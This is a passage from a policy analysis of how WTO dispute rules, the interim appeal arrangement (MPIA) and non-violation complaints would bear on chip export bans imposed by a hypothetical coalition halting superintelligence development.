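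Country A should expect the same from the United States if it wins a case about chips. A panel victory could still be useful. In July 2026, a panel circulated its report on Chinese complaints about Türkiye's restrictions on electric vehicles. Türkiye has not joined the arrangement that rules out appeals into the void, but it agreed with China to ask other members for more time, most recently until 17 December, so that the two could keep looking for a solution.

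The void may also discourage governments from suing. Pahis found that governments started only about seven disputes a year from 2020 to 2022, compared with an average of 24 a year over the previous quarter-century. Yet 14 of the 22 disputes involved at least one government that was free to block the result, so some complainants evidently thought a case was worth bringing anyway.

### The interim appeal arrangement

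In April 2020, nineteen WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree that, in disputes with each other, they will not appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. The losing side can instead appeal to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, whose decision is final. The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) sets a 90-day deadline for the decision, and the normal rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. Colombia and the European Union completed the first such appeal in 2022, in a dispute over frozen fries, and the arbitrators met the deadline.

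In March 2026, the MPIA participants included the European Union, Japan, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Malaysia, but not the United States, South Korea, Taiwan or India (Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026)). Cambodia joined in September, bringing the total to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The total counts the 27 EU countries individually.

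MPIA members can still block a ruling in a dispute with a non-member by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals. The European Union has done this. In February 2026 it told other governments that it would explain its objections to a panel's findings once an appeal was possible, and it blamed Indonesia for turning down repeated offers to arbitrate (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026)). It also complained that Indonesia had used an appeal to block a 2022 ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports. Indonesia kept that ban, which is a close parallel to a ban on chip exports.

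Country A could avoid this treatment quite easily. Any WTO member can join the MPIA by sending a notification. The arrangement then covers its future disputes with other MPIA members, as well as pending ones in which the panel has not yet issued its interim report, which gives the parties its draft findings. Country A could therefore sue the European Union or Japan first and join later, as long as it joined before that report.

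One possible way out for the suppliers would be to withdraw from the MPIA, which a member can do at any time. The participants intend it to keep covering pending disputes, so the European Union would have to leave before Country A filed its complaint. Leaving would be embarrassing for the EU because it urges other governments to join.

A supplier could also refuse to sign the arbitration agreement. The arrangement's participants only "indicate their intention" to sign a separate agreement for each dispute, within 60 days of the panel's creation. A supplier that refused would be breaking a public promise, but Country A might have no way to compel it. Country A should get that signature before relying on an enforceable result.

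### Machines and finished chips

The MPIA divides the five suppliers in the test case according to what they sell:

| Supplier | Main goods | In the MPIA? | Could it block a ruling for Country A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, memory, some chipmaking equipment | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | Finished processors | No | Yes |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | No | Yes |
| Netherlands, through the European Union | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Yes | Only if Country A stays outside the MPIA |
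| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes | Only if Country A stays outside the MPIA |

The three suppliers outside the MPIA could still agree to arbitrate a particular case. Türkiye did so in a dispute with the European Union over medicines. But a government that expects to lose has little reason to give up the option of blocking the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals. South Korea used this option after losing a case to Japan.

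An enforceable ruling is therefore most likely to cover chipmaking equipment, the goods that a halt coalition has most reason to restrict. Such a ruling would do little for Country A, which has no chip factory. Country B could benefit most if, like China, it had a chip industry and belonged to the MPIA. But Country B would have to defeat a much stronger security defence before enforcement mattered.

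Even if the Netherlands lost, American controls on foreign-made machines might stop ASML from delivering, because a ruling against the European Union would not bind the United States. Country A would need a separate ruling against the American restriction, and the United States could block that ruling.

The Dutch government also could not use American pressure as an excuse. Continuing to refuse licences under its own law would still breach the ruling. It might instead end the Dutch ban and leave the American rules to stop the sale, which would comply with the ruling but still leave Country A without a machine.

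Compliance may be slow even when nobody has blocked the ruling. The European Union had planned to change its rules on palm oil biofuels after disputes with Malaysia and Indonesia, but the European Parliament objected to the changes in July 2026 and they missed their September date. In the same month, the United States submitted another status report, numbered addendum 247, on a copyright dispute it had lost in 2000.

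### Compensation without a finding of breach

Country A could also bring a non-violation complaint, which avoids arguing over the suppliers' security claims. In this type of complaint, a WTO member argues that another member's measure has deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement, whether or not the measure breaks any rule. If the complaint succeeds, the other member does not have to withdraw the measure. The panel recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which may include compensation. An arbitrator can estimate the loss and suggest ways to settle, but those suggestions are not binding.

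The United States promoted non-violation claims in December 2024, in the same paper that offered faster arbitration over security disputes. In a passage quoted by the IELP Blog, it called such a claim "the appropriate response" for a member that wants help restoring the balance of trade concessions.

*Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff, 2023) goes further. It proposes that no panel should judge a security claim, but that every country harmed by the measure could retaliate immediately. Maruyama and Wolff argue that a government should not be able to withdraw from part of a trade bargain while everyone else remains bound by the rest. Both are former general counsels of the Office of the US Trade Representative, and Wolff was also a deputy head of the WTO. They think the United States will not accept binding WTO rulings again without a compromise of this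 kind. The trade law scholar Nicolas Lamp argued in 2019 for using non-violation claims to rebalance trade after security measures, instead of asking panels to rule on the measures themselves.

This approach would suit a halt coalition quite well. If its members believe that unmonitored chips endanger everyone, they should be willing to pay to keep the chips from non-parties. A panel would not have to decide whether superintelligence is an emergency, and Country A would avoid years of litigation. The prospect of paying would also discourage suppliers from restricting sales that posed little danger.

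However, a non-violation complaint under the existing rules would be difficult for Country A. In the standard example, a country promises a lower tariff and then introduces a subsidy that cancels the advantage for foreign sellers. Country A is a buyer, and no supplier has made a similar promise to sell it chips. Country A would have to persuade a panel that the general ban on export restrictions gave it a reasonable expectation that it could buy them. The suppliers would answer that every member knew about export controls and the security exception when it joined.

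The nearest precedent is a GATT case in which Nicaragua made a non-violation complaint about the American trade embargo of 1985. The panel had no authority to examine the American security claim, and it declined to decide whether a security measure could support such a complaint. It also observed that permission to retaliate would mean little to Nicaragua, because the embargo had already stopped trade between the two countries. Country A would be better placed to retaliate because it would still trade with the suppliers in other goods.

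Maruyama and Wolff note that governments have rarely used non-violation complaints. Without a special agreement, a supplier could also block an unfavourable report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals, as in an ordinary case. The arbitration in the 2024 American plan would have reduced this problem.

An immediate right to retaliate would also favour large economies. China or the European Union can impose tariffs that hurt American exporters. If Country A imposed tariffs on all five suppliers, it would raise the cost of goods from several of the world's main technology producers, probably without changing their policy. Naidu makes a related objection to the American view that governments should judge their own security claims, arguing that this would give industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use.

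Country B could also start retaliating without a neutral body first checking the amount. If it overestimated its loss, the suppliers might respond with measures of their own. A halt coalition would be better off with the version in which an arbitrator sets the amount, because the coalition has an interest in keeping the dispute limited.

### Retaliation outside the WTO

Country B might not bring a case. China has obtained quicker results by restricting exports of minerals than by suing over American chip controls. On 2 December 2024 the United States expanded its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in some chips, optical equipment and ammunition. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals.

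The dispute escalated at the end of September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths, which would have covered some foreign products containing only traces of Chinese material. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its newest restrictions for a year. China also suspended its ban on the three minerals.

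The truce also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so the mineral controls were not the only reason the ownership rule was suspended. But China got that suspension within about six weeks of the rule's announcement, whereas its WTO complaint had not reached a panel in almost three years. A rival with a similar hold over minerals could put more pressure on a halt coalition than any WTO ruling could.

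Country A probably lacks such a product. It would most likely look for other suppliers, as South Korea did after Japan imposed export controls in 2019 on materials for making chips and screens. By 2020 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which manufacturers use to etch and clean chips, had fallen by more than four-fifths from their 2018 level. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running with stocks, domestic production and purchases from elsewhere. Sales of Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, held up much better because Japan approved licences and buyers had fewer alternatives.

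Japan therefore lost sales of the material that others could replace, and its hold over South Korean chip production weakened. A halt coalition would face the same risk with ordinary chips if China stayed outside the treaty and sold its own, but much less risk with extreme ultraviolet machines, which nobody else makes.

### Does legality still matter?

It is easy to argue that losing a WTO case doesn't matter. The United States has lost several disputes since 2020 without having to change the policies at issue, and Indonesia still has its nickel export ban. A government that sincerely feared a catastrophe would not give up its chip controls to avoid higher tariffs on its exports. Even binding rulings take years, and the loser can accept retaliation instead of complying.

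The suppliers are also losing confidence in the WTO's rules. At the WTO's failed ministerial conference in March 2026, the United States wanted members to discuss making most-favoured-nation treatment conditional. *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026) reports that the European Commission has also suggested clubs of like-minded countries whose "benefits are only available to participants, on a reciprocal basis". This closely resembles the membership condition, but a club that offers its members new benefits is easier to justify than one that takes away outsiders' existing right to buy.

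WTO legality matters more to some suppliers than to others. American law prevents private companies from suing the government for breaking WTO rules, and European courts generally refuse to strike down EU measures on that ground. Domestic judges are therefore unlikely to end a chip ban for Country A. But the European Union's own treaties bind its institutions to its WTO commitments, and officials who draft an export ban have to explain how it complies. Legislatures can also make a ban conditional on WTO compliance, as Congress did in its diamond law. If the Dutch parliament did the same for lithography machines, a WTO ruling against the ban could end it without retaliation.

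A lawful condition would also make it easier to recruit members. The coalition would want Singapore and Malaysia to join because chips pass through both countries, and Britain and Canada because both have AI laboratories. All four belong to the MPIA and have promised to accept binding rulings in disputes with its other members. If they joined the halt treaty and applied its ban, Country A could bring an enforceable case against them too. Their governments would reasonably ask the United States why they should accept a legal risk that it could avoid by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

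A ruling can also give other countries a reason to retaliate, even if the loser blocks it. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the Union to impose countermeasures when it wins before a panel and the other side appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Such retaliation may be unlawful, because WTO rules forbid members to retaliate without permission. China retaliated against the American metal tariffs without permission, lost the resulting case in 2023 and then blocked the ruling with the same kind of appeal. Still, a government that retaliates after winning a case will get more sympathy than one that does so on its own judgment, and several non-parties with favourable rulings could coordinate their tariffs.

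For a halt treaty, recruitment is the most important of these reasons. The five suppliers could probably withstand retaliation from Country A, but they could not sustain a halt alone. They would need transit countries to stop resales, other chipmakers to refuse replacement orders, and large buyers to accept inspections. Many of the governments involved depend on trade rules more than the United States does, and the treaty they would be joining would itself depend on states keeping their promises even when doing so was against their interests.
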